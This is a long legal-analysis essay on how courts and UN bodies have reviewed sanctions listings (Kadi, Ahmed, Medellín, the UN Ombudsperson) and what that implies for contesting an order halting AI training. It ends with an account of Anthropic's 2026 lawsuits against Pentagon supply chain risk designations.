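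Zinn called the UN procedure "a denial of basic legal remedies". The state that proposes a name can also sit on the committee that decides, so "the accuser is also the judge". A person who was never linked to al-Qaeda had to explain why he *no longer* met the listing criteria, without knowing why the committee thought he had ever met them. Zinn compared such a person to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Lord Hope quoted some of this criticism in *Ahmed*. Zinn did not base his own decision on it, however, and he left the listing and the Canadian asset freeze in place.

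Zinn's order was unusually specific. It gave the government 15 days to make travel arrangements and required it to ensure that Abdelrazik appeared before him in Ottawa at 2 p.m. on 7 July, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Court Orders Canadian Government to Bring Abdelrazik Home* (2009). The hearing let Zinn check that the government had obeyed. It also brought the journey under another exception in the travel ban, for travel needed for a judicial process, which would have helped if a transit country had objected. The government backed down, and Abdelrazik flew home in June 2009. He stayed on the UN list, with his assets frozen, until the committee removed him in November 2011.

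### What a legislature can repair

Parliament repaired the defect in *Ahmed* within a week because the judges had invited it to. They had said that ministers lacked a power that Parliament could grant them, and Lord Phillips stressed that the ruling upheld Parliament's supremacy.

Canada's Parliament could not have answered Zinn in the same way. The Charter lets legislatures override some rights by express declaration, for up to five years at a time, but not the right to enter the country. Parliament could have passed a statute setting out grounds for refusing a passport, but the government would still have had to justify each refusal to a judge. The EU institutions were in a similar position after *Kadi*, because no ordinary regulation could take away the right to a hearing.

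A developer that won a case like *Ahmed* might therefore keep its victory only until lawmakers passed a bill authorizing the halt. That could take longer than the week it took in Britain, where the government had a majority in the House of Commons and the bill was aimed at suspected terrorists, who have little support in any parliament. A large AI company has employees, investors and lobbyists, and if lawmakers were already divided over the halt, the developer could finish the training run before they agreed on a clearer law.

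## American courts: Medellín, the Montreal Protocol case and Kadi's own suit

An American developer would probably argue first that the government had no legal power to act, the argument that won *Ahmed*. It would have more support in the United States, because an international decision usually has no force in American courts until Congress gives it some. Those courts enforce a treaty directly only if it is self-executing. A decision that an international body later makes under the treaty has an even weaker claim to direct enforcement, because the Senate never voted on it.

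### The Montreal Protocol case

The 1987 Montreal Protocol commits countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1997 its parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting, by 2005, except for "critical uses" to be settled at later meetings. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They attached the conditions that governments take account of available stocks and keep critical uses to the feasible minimum.

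The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then permitted the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because the American stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the whole year's allocation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against NRDC in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It did accept that the group could sue, since the experts' figures implied that the rule would give skin cancer to two to four of its nearly half a million members.

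It argued that the parties' decisions limited what the EPA could do, because the Clean Air Act let the EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol, and the Protocol allowed production only to the extent that the parties decided. Judge Raymond Randolph answered that the decisions were not "law" and that no federal court could enforce them. If they were law, he reasoned, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other countries amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He read the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether Congress may do either, and called the decisions political commitments that governments enforce by negotiation.

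Randolph compared the Protocol to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agree to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. He wrote that nobody would think the later agreement had changed American law. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed soon afterwards that everyone seemed "pretty taken" with the passage on delegation, although the court had avoided deciding that issue.

The court's reasoning is more convincing for the conditions than for the tonnage. The Protocol itself bans all production beyond what the parties permit, so it would be hard to call an EPA allowance of twice the agreed amount consistent with the Protocol. But the EPA had stayed within the limit. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was narrow and left open whether American courts must follow the judgment of an international tribunal that the United States has promised to obey.

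The same legislation shows how Congress can adopt international decisions in advance. The parties can tighten the Protocol's schedules by "adjustment", without new ratification, and the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include such adjustments. Both sides agreed that the critical-use decisions were not adjustments, so the court never ruled whether adopting adjustments in advance is constitutional. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, and told the EPA to follow the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. A fixed date removes most of the delegation problem, but it would not work for halt findings, which would concern systems that did not exist when Congress voted.

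Congress could instead give an American agency the final decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which the Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company's calculations, partly because the commission kept the final decision. An agency that reviewed each halt finding before adopting it would be in a similar legal position. But it would have to be free to reject findings, which other governments might not like.

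### Medellín and the limits of a president's promise

Two years after the NRDC case, the Supreme Court took up a version of the question Edwards had left open. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, held that the United States had failed to tell 51 named Mexicans under arrest that they could contact their consulate. It ordered a review of their convictions, even where state rules said it was too late to raise the issue. One of the men, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas for murdering two teenage girls. In February 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and a week later his government withdrew from the agreement that had given the international court jurisdiction. The Texas courts refused to comply.

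In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas. Everyone accepted that the United States had an international obligation to obey the International Court of Justice's judgment, but Chief Justice John Roberts held that this did not make it domestic law. In Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the court's decisions, and Roberts read this as a promise that its political branches would act later. He also noted that the article lets a state that wins its case and is ignored go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. There would be "nothing to veto", he wrote, if American judges had to enforce the judgment automatically.

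The same seems to be true of Security Council decisions, because the promise in Article 25 to carry them out is also addressed to governments. In 1976, in *Diggs v. Richardson*, the appeals court in Washington refused to enforce a Security Council resolution that called on states to avoid dealings with South Africa over Namibia.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, wanted courts to look at each treaty's subject and context, and worried about some 70 other treaties with similar clauses. Roberts replied that under that approach senators would never know what they were voting for. His test is more predictable, but treaties with many members rarely contain the language it requires. Countries give treaties domestic effect in different ways, so negotiators have little reason to write a clause about American courts. The drafters of a treaty on halt findings would need to write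 one anyway, or count on Congress to pass a statute.

Bush's instruction did not help Medellín either. The government argued that the treaties implicitly let the President carry them out. The majority held that Congress is responsible for turning such a treaty into domestic law, and that a president who does it alone acts against the understanding on which the Senate approved the treaty. So joining an AI treaty would not by itself allow a president to order a developer to stop training.

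Congress can give international rulings domestic force. It has given awards from the World Bank's investment tribunals the same standing as a final judgment of a state court, but only for the money awarded. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that American courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments that order someone to do something or to stop. A halt finding would be an order to stop, so Congress would have to pass a new statute to give it domestic force.

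Relying on Congress is also risky because it may not act. A bill to carry out the international court's judgment was pending when Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and Congress never passed it.

### The statutes a president could use

Congress has already passed legislation to implement Security Council sanctions. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 lets the President cut economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals when the Council calls for measures under Article 41. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) doesn't depend on the UN. Under IEEPA, the President must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and may then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

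Presidents often cite both Acts. The September 2001 order under which the Treasury froze Kadi's assets cited both, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Kadi v. Geithner* (2012). This makes a challenge like the one in *Ahmed* much harder, because even if a judge held that the older Act did not extend to individuals, the freeze would still rest on the newer one.

Congress wrote neither statute with a halt in mind. The 1945 Act applies only to Security Council measures, so a finding by a new AI body outside the UN would not trigger it. IEEPA fits a foreign developer that rents American data centres, since the powers it lists include prohibiting the "use" of property. To use IEEPA against an American company training a model in Texas, the government would have to describe the threat as largely foreign and then find a foreign interest in the chips, the model or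 the company. Foreign shareholders or lenders might supply that interest, but a foreign threat would be harder to find.

In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court made IEEPA a riskier basis for novel measures. President Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation to put tariffs on imports from almost every country, but in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* six justices held that the Act gives no power to impose tariffs. The ruling doesn't affect ordinary sanctions. Roberts named blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows, so a freeze like Kadi's is as secure as before.

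The justices disagreed about how skeptically to treat a president's claim to large new powers under an old statute. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which a power of great economic importance needs clear authorization from Congress, and they refused to exempt emergency statutes. Three others in the majority reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. The three dissenters thought it should not apply in foreign affairs. Roberts's reply dealt mostly with tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone. So there is no majority either way on whether the doctrine would apply to a president who used IEEPA to halt a leading AI company. A developer would certainly argue that it did, and the sums at stake would support that argument.

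The tariff case also shows that an early win may bring little immediate relief. The importers won in the lower courts in 2025, but those courts suspended their own rulings, and the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A developer could likewise win in the lower courts and still have to keep its training run switched off during the appeals.

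Congress can also override an international commitment by statute. In 1971 it allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, despite a Security Council embargo. In *Diggs v. Shultz*, the appeals court in Washington recognised that this broke US obligations under the UN Charter but held that courts could do nothing about it. An AI company with enough support in Congress might find it easier to seek a statute overriding a halt finding than to sue.

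### Kadi against the Treasury

Kadi's American case was about evidence and procedure, since the Treasury's power to list him was hardly in doubt. He asked the Treasury to reconsider in December 2001, and it refused in a twenty-page memorandum in March 2004. According to a timeline by the Charity & Security Network, he sued in January 2009, seven weeks after the European Commission renewed its own freeze on his assets.

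The judge, John Bates, applied the usual American test for decisions by federal agencies, under which a court sets aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious" but does not replace the agency's judgment with its own. Earlier rulings had called this review "extremely deferential" in matters of national security and foreign policy. The Treasury needed only a "reason to believe" that Kadi had funded terrorists, and it could rely on hearsay and newspaper articles.

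It also had much more evidence than the European Commission did. The file ran to more than 2,800 pages, much of it from Kadi himself, and had a classified part that only the judge could read. Some of the allegations, such as the claims about his Albanian companies, were ones that the EU's judges rejected a year later. Others were new. In 1998, for instance, Kadi had sent $1.25 million to the personal account of Wa'el Julaidan, the man who had recommended Al-Ayadi to him. Kadi said that the money was for student housing in Yemen and produced a table that matched the payments to building invoices. Bates noticed that the table left $100,000 unexplained, and that one payment of $300,000 had never reached the building company's account. He held that the Treasury could reasonably disbelieve Kadi, and that Kadi's intentions didn't matter, because money given for charitable work frees up other money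 for terrorism.

Kadi pointed out that investigators in other countries had cleared him, but Bates gave this no weight. Those decisions came after March 2004, so they were not in the file under review, and Bates would have been reluctant to rely on them anyway because other countries had different evidence and standards of proof. Limiting review to the file could badly hurt an AI developer. If it retrained its model after an agency's decision and the new version passed every test, a court reviewing that decision would probably refuse to look at the results. The developer would have to ask the agency for a new decision.

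The constitutional claims failed too. It was unclear whether Kadi, a foreigner living abroad, could invoke the Constitution at all. In earlier cases, the answer had depended on property or presence in the United States. An Iranian opposition group with an office in Washington and a claim to a small bank account had qualified, while an Irish group with neither had not. Bates assumed that Kadi qualified and found that he had received enough process. His lawyers had met Treasury officials at least four times, and he had sent a 41-page reply to written questions about twelve areas of concern. Bates said that he was sympathetic to Kadi's "disadvantage" but held that Kadi had no right to see the classified evidence.

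Kadi appealed, then dropped the appeal in July 2012 (Bennett 2012, *Kadi Voluntarily Dismisses Sanctions Appeal*). The Treasury took him off its list in November 2014.

### Notice, unclassified evidence and a chance to reply

Other claimants have had more success on procedural grounds. KindHearts, an Ohio charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, persuaded a federal judge in 2008 to block its designation as a terrorist organisation until the court had reviewed the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen*. The judge later found that the Treasury had given inadequate notice. It had listed every possible ground for designation without telling the charity which ones applied, and it had mislaid some of the charity's replies.

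In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, decided a case brought by the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi charity. It held that the Treasury had violated due process by disclosing only part of its reasons and by failing to consider ways to reduce the secrecy, such as summarising the classified evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read it. But the judges upheld the designation, calling these errors harmless because they thought a better procedure would not have changed the result. This reasoning is uncomfortable when part of the evidence is secret, because the judges had to guess how the charity would have answered material it had never seen. Bates applied the same reasoning in Kadi's suit, holding that the later exchanges had cured any unfairness in 2001.

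The most useful precedent for a company is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), from the appeals court in Washington. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The committee, a group of federal agencies that screens foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had seen none of the evidence. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could still review whether the procedure had been fair. They held that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence.

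The judges sent the case back to the lower court so that Ralls could get its hearing, but they did not rule that the wind farms were safe or that the company could keep them. The case settled in 2015. Still, the ruling applies even when the decision comes from the President and concerns national security. Anthropic, an AI developer, faced the same combination in its 2026 lawsuits. For a halt order, the unclassified evidence might well include the test results, which a developer would most want to see.

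Governments can sometimes meet the requirement without disclosing the documents themselves. In *Fares v. Smith* (2017), people and a company that the Treasury had listed as drug traffickers complained that its notice gave too little detail about the reasons. They lost, and the appeals court in Washington agreed in 2018 that a summary could be enough where the underlying material was sensitive.

### Why Kadi won in Luxembourg and lost in Washington

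The two final rulings on Kadi came sixteen months apart and covered several of the same allegations.

| | EU, July 2013 | United States, March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision under review | The Commission's relisting of November 2008 | The Treasury's refusal of March 2004 |
| Evidence for the freeze | A summary about a page long | More than 2,800 pages and a classified file |
| Test | The authority must prove at least one sufficient reason | The file must reasonably support the decision |
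| Hiring of Al-Ayadi in 1992 | Too old by 2008 without further evidence | Still relevant as part of the history |
| Result | Annulment upheld | Designation upheld |

American deference explains part of the difference. Bates looked at the file as a whole, as the Treasury had, while the EU's judges examined the support for each allegation separately. But the evidence probably mattered at least as much. The EU's judges might have upheld the freeze if they had seen the record of the payments to Julaidan, though outsiders cannot know how much the classified part would have added.

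Deference also does not protect an agency that has no evidence on file. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington sent a terrorist designation back to the State Department, partly because the court could not tell which facts the department had relied on. Bates distinguished that case because the Treasury had explained its decision to Kadi at length. An American agency with only a one-page notice from an international AI body could not give such an explanation and might lose even under the most deferential test.

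## The UN Ombudsperson: review inside the international body

Kadi sued in Luxembourg and Washington, but only the Sanctions Committee could take his name off the UN list. It did so in October 2012 on the recommendation of an official called the Ombudsperson. The Security Council had created this post in 2009 to review requests for removal, largely because courts had begun to rule against governments that enforced its list.

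### From the Focal Point to the Ombudsperson

The first UN listings of individuals, in 2000, came with no procedure for removal, and from 2002 people like Kadi could apply only through a government. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) describes the Focal Point for delisting, which the Council set up in December 2006 under Resolution 1730. This office in the UN Secretariat accepted requests directly from listed people and forwarded them to the right committee. It decided only whether a repeat request contained anything new and did not assess the merits.

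Several governments wanted more than this. A group of like-minded states, which today includes Switzerland, Sweden and the Netherlands, proposed options such as a panel of experts and a special advocate with access to intelligence. Denmark's proposal prevailed. It borrowed from the Scandinavian ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public authorities but usually cannot overrule them.

For *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, Lang (2022) interviewed all the former ombudspersons, as well as diplomats who had helped draft the resolutions. Lang concludes that the 2008 *Kadi* judgment was the strongest push for reform, because it raised the fear that al-Qaeda would route its money through Europe. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, there was also concern that other regions would take binding resolutions less seriously if Europe stopped carrying them out. Reform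 was also easier because the Obama administration had just taken office and the permanent members could still reach compromises. The Council created the Ombudsperson in Resolution 1904 of December 2009.

The Kadi judgment cannot explain every change to the listing process. In June 2008, three months before the judgment, the Security Council had already told its sanctions committee to review every listing at least once every three years. But by then the Council had reason to expect that Kadi would win, because Advocate General Maduro had sided with him that January.

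The new post was weak at first, because any one of the committee's fifteen members could still keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal. The EU's General Court cited this weakness in September 2010, when it annulled Kadi's second EU listing and held that the Ombudsperson was not equivalent to judicial review. Security Council Resolution 1989 reversed the rule in June 2011. A recommendation to delist now takes effect unless all fifteen members agree to reject it, or one of them has the question sent to the Security Council. The change fixed one of the defects the court had named, but the court was not the only influence, since Kimberly Prost, the Canadian judge who was the first Ombudsperson, had also proposed changes.

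### A petition from start to finish

Information gathering begins when the Ombudsperson accepts a petition and sends it to the committee. It lasts four months, and the Ombudsperson can extend it by two. During this time the office writes to the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's states of nationality and residence, and any other government likely to have relevant information. It asks for evidence as well as opinions. If no state that proposed the listing opposes removal, the Ombudsperson can shorten this stage.

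The Ombudsperson then holds a dialogue with the petitioner, which lasts two months and can run for two more. The Ombudsperson usually travels to interview the petitioner and meets local officials on the same trip. The interview is the closest thing to a hearing in the procedure. Petitioners may bring a lawyer, and 64 of the first 112 did.

The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report and recommends keeping or removing the name. The test is whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. According to the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), the Ombudsperson considers only the information gathered during the review and makes no assumptions about what the committee knew when it listed the person. A national court's findings are relevant but not binding. Applying the test to the present helps people whose circumstances have changed. An Ombudsperson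 could, for example, weigh the later investigations that the American judge did not consider in Kadi's case. But a petitioner never gets a ruling on whether the original listing was a mistake.

Once the report is available in the UN's six official languages, the Ombudsperson presents it to the committee. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, the listing normally continues. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members decide within that time to keep them. If the members cannot agree, any of them can have the question referred to the Security Council, which has another 60 days to decide. The Council's ordinary voting rules apply, so a permanent member can veto the removal.

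The case of Lionel Dumont, whom the committee removed in February 2025, shows how long each stage takes in practice.

| Stage | Time allowed | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Four months, plus up to two | 28 December 2023 to 28 June 2024 |
| Dialogue and report | Two months, plus up to two | Report submitted 28 October 2024 |
| Presentation to the committee | Depends partly on translation | 23 December 2024 |
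| Decision to remove | 60 days | 21 February 2025 |
| Formal notice, with a redacted report | | 19 March 2025 |

The five most recent decisions that the office had published by March 2025 took between twelve and a half and fourteen months from the day the petition went to the committee, with an average of a little over thirteen. A review body for AI findings would have to work much faster.

### What petitioners have won

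By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, it removed 67 people, 28 organisations and one duplicate entry from the list. It removed four more people on its own initiative before their reviews ended.

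That is a success rate of 69%, but the rate has fallen over time. The committee had granted 57 of the 74 petitions it had decided by early 2018, according to an earlier update from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, and 65 of 88 by December 2021 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson 2021). Petitioners won only seven of the seventeen cases decided since then. The most likely explanation is that the committee removed the worst listings first. Lang describes how the committee mostly rubber-stamped American proposals after 11 September 2001, and finds that plainly false listings have since become rarer.

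Kadi's removal is the best known. It ended an EU freeze that had continued despite his first two court victories, though the US Treasury kept him on its separate list for another two years. Nobody outside the procedure can say why the Ombudsperson found for him in the same year that an American judge upheld the US freeze, because the comprehensive reports are confidential, even in successful cases.

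Because of this secrecy, the office also has no public case law, so a lawyer preparing a petition cannot look up what persuaded the Ombudsperson in earlier cases. In 2024 the office suggested publishing redacted reports in cases where the committee had removed the person from the list, but it recognised that governments might share less if they expected their information to become public. Since June 2024, under Resolution 2734, petitioners themselves have received a redacted version of the full report, whether they win or lose. Before that they received only a summary.

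Few people use the procedure. The office received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024, and accepted one in the next six months. It suspects that many listed people don't know it exists, and has been trying to publicize its work in South-East Asia and elsewhere.

### Evidence and independence

The Ombudsperson can ask a government for evidence but cannot order it to reply. In the two cases that finished between April and September 2024, seven states never answered. Others said whether they supported removal from the list but gave no facts. The office has arrangements for access to classified information with 22 governments or agencies, plus one ad hoc arrangement, so it can sometimes see the kind of material that no court in Europe was shown in Kadi's case. Otherwise it relies on public sources, what the petitioner provides and whatever governments choose to send.

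Silence from the states behind a listing can help the petitioner, because the office expects those states to answer the petitioner's claims and not just repeat the published summary. But it also makes mistakes more likely in both directions. An Ombudsperson who has not seen the intelligence may recommend delisting someone dangerous, or may believe a confident but unsupported statement from a security service.

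The terms of the job are a more persistent source of complaint. Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in January 2022 (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022). In *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum* (2023), he told the committee that the UN classed him as a consultant. The department that services the Security Council formally supervised him, evaluated his performance and had to approve his travel. His two staff also formally reported to that department. The post has a fixed term in principle, but he worked under a series of contracts with no guarantee of renewal.

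A judge serving on those terms would be considered independent in few legal systems. But Malanjum also said that nobody had ever approached him about how to handle a case. He warned that the arrangement depended on the goodwill of particular UN officials, and that their successors could easily undo it.

The UN's cash shortage has since made matters worse. In one recent case, Malanjum had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because there was no money for the trip. The committee allowed two extra months, the money became available and the interview took place. He did not think the delay had made the procedure unfair, but he warned against treating it as a precedent. Slow translation has also delayed decisions, and funding for his own contracts has become less certain.

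Gaps between ombudspersons are another weakness, because the office has no deputy. In February 2018, when only a former Ombudsperson had presented cases, it published an "update" instead of its usual half-yearly report. In March 2025 Malanjum resigned, effective 1 October. He gave no reason in his report, but said the long notice should let the UN appoint a successor without a gap.

The office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, a summary by a research organisation that follows the Council. The committee also had no chair in late March 2025 and again in early February 2026, when the Council's president had to transmit the *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) instead. The committee continues to take names off the list, most recently three entries on 24 October 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions'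 *October 26, 2026* (2026).

### People on the other lists

The Ombudsperson serves only the list that covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State. It is the longest of the UN's lists of individuals, but the others together contain more names. Biersteker and van den Herik give two reasons for the restriction: most of the lawsuits concerned this list, and the Council did not want removals to complicate peace negotiations where it uses sanctions as leverage. An official accused of obstructing a peace process, for example, has therefore had only the Focal Point.

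People on the other lists also began to sue in the 2010s. The Council came close to extending the Ombudsperson's mandate in October 2022, when its resolution on gangs in Haiti mentioned an "intent to consider" doing so. A year later it renewed the Haiti sanctions and promised only to support fair procedures, including through the Focal Point.

In July 2024 the Security Council chose to improve the Focal Point instead. Malta and the United States drafted Resolution 2744, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024), and the Council adopted it unanimously. The resolution replaces the 2006 procedure for every list except the one the Ombudsperson covers. In it, the Council also asked the Secretary-General to appoint a new Focal Point to run the new procedure. The United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024) adds that the Council set up a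 working group on general sanctions issues. According to the United Nations' page about delisting, the new procedure would apply only after the Secretary-General appointed the new Focal Point.

Biersteker and van den Herik regard the resolution as a significant improvement, but in their March 2026 article they still find a "legitimacy deficit" in the UN's sanctions on individuals. They say a fair removal procedure needs, among other things, an independent reviewer and a binding decision.

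### Why judges still wanted a court

In July 2013, two years after the Security Council reversed the consensus rule, the EU's highest court took the same view as the General Court had in 2010. It held that the UN's procedures still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. On its reasoning, a listed person needs a court that can declare the listing unlawful and annul it from the beginning. An Ombudsperson who makes recommendations based only on present evidence cannot do this.

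The question before the European Court of Human Rights was whether the UN offered equivalent protection, but the two Swiss cases were poor tests of the Ombudsperson. Nada was removed from the list three months before the post was created, and Al-Dulimi was on the Iraq list, which the Ombudsperson never covered. In *Al-Dulimi* the judges nevertheless noted the consistent criticism of the UN's removal procedures and held that access to those procedures could not replace scrutiny by a national court.

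Malanjum has suggested that EU judges later changed their minds. He told the committee that an EU court had recognised his office, rather than national and regional courts, as the appropriate place for removal requests. He cited a 2016 judgment on Mohammed al-Ghabra, one of the men who defeated the British Treasury in *Ahmed*. That judgment came from the General Court, which cannot overrule the 2013 decision, so he probably overstates its significance.

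The case for the office rests mainly on its results. According to Lang, its supporters think it protects people about as well as a court could in such a political setting, and would extend it to other lists. Critics say it makes an unfair system look respectable. Lang finds the design inadequate but the practice surprisingly effective. Neither the committee nor the Council has ever overridden a recommendation to delist. A removal also takes effect in every country that applies the UN list, whereas Kadi's victories in court covered only the EU.

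That unbroken record is impressive. Governments may respect the recommendations, or ombudspersons on short contracts may avoid recommending removals that a powerful state would fight. Malanjum's statement that nobody ever pressured him supports the first explanation, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily rule out the second. No permanent member has yet cared enough about a name to use its veto.

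## Anthropic's 2026 cases: an AI developer contests security findings

Kadi and the other people on the UN lists had to answer claims about their money and associates, while an AI developer would mostly be arguing about its own product. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, began to do so in March 2026, when it sued the US government for declaring it a risk to national security. No treaty or international body was involved, so the cases leave open how a court would treat a binding international finding. But the judges had to decide how far to trust officials' claims about an AI system, and two federal courts reached opposite results within a month of each other.

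### The Pentagon's two designations

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that limited what it could do with the model. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to drop those limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

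On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, that no military contractor could do any business with it, and that the decision was final.

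Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He relied on two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier if doing so is necessary for national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
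|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
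| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August | Exclusion upheld, 25 September |

Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, both on 9 March. The district court in San Francisco heard the challenge under section 3252, together with complaints about the two announcements of 27 February. The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the 2018 Act.

Anthropic asked both courts for interim relief. Judge Rita Lin granted it in San Francisco on 26 March, suspending the designation and both announcements. The D.C. Circuit refused it on 8 April. According to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during an active conflict. Anthropic had estimated its possible losses in the billions of dollars. The refusal made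 Judge Lin's order much less useful in practice, because the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 Act.

### San Francisco: no basis to suspect sabotage

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with the company. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation.

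Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the model does not change by itself. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute this evidence. It relied instead on the concern that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

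That left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. The government's evidence was that Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon in the press, insisted on its two limits, and once questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no "articulable basis" in this evidence to suspect sabotage. She accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but the Pentagon, like the State Department in 2010, had put too little evidence on the record for deference to help it.

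She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech. Here the motive was unusually easy to prove, because Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in public.

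The government replied that the refusal to change the contract would have been enough. Lin did not believe it, because the Pentagon had worked under the same kind of limits for two years without raising a security concern, and had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance in that time. The government had also said in court that it would still have worried about hidden changes to Claude if Anthropic had accepted its terms. That statement damaged its case, because it meant the company could not have avoided the designation by signing.

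Several of the officials' own actions undermined their case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. A government might reasonably keep negotiating with a difficult supplier, but it is harder to see why it would do so with one it suspected of planning sabotage.

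Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert attacks by adversaries and does not cover a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped two of the safeguards that Congress and its own regulations required. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

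Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that the President had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier at any time. But she cancelled the designation, made her injunction permanent and refused to suspend it for even seven days, because the government had complied with the earlier order for five months without identifying any harm.

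### Washington: what Anthropic does, not why

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk.

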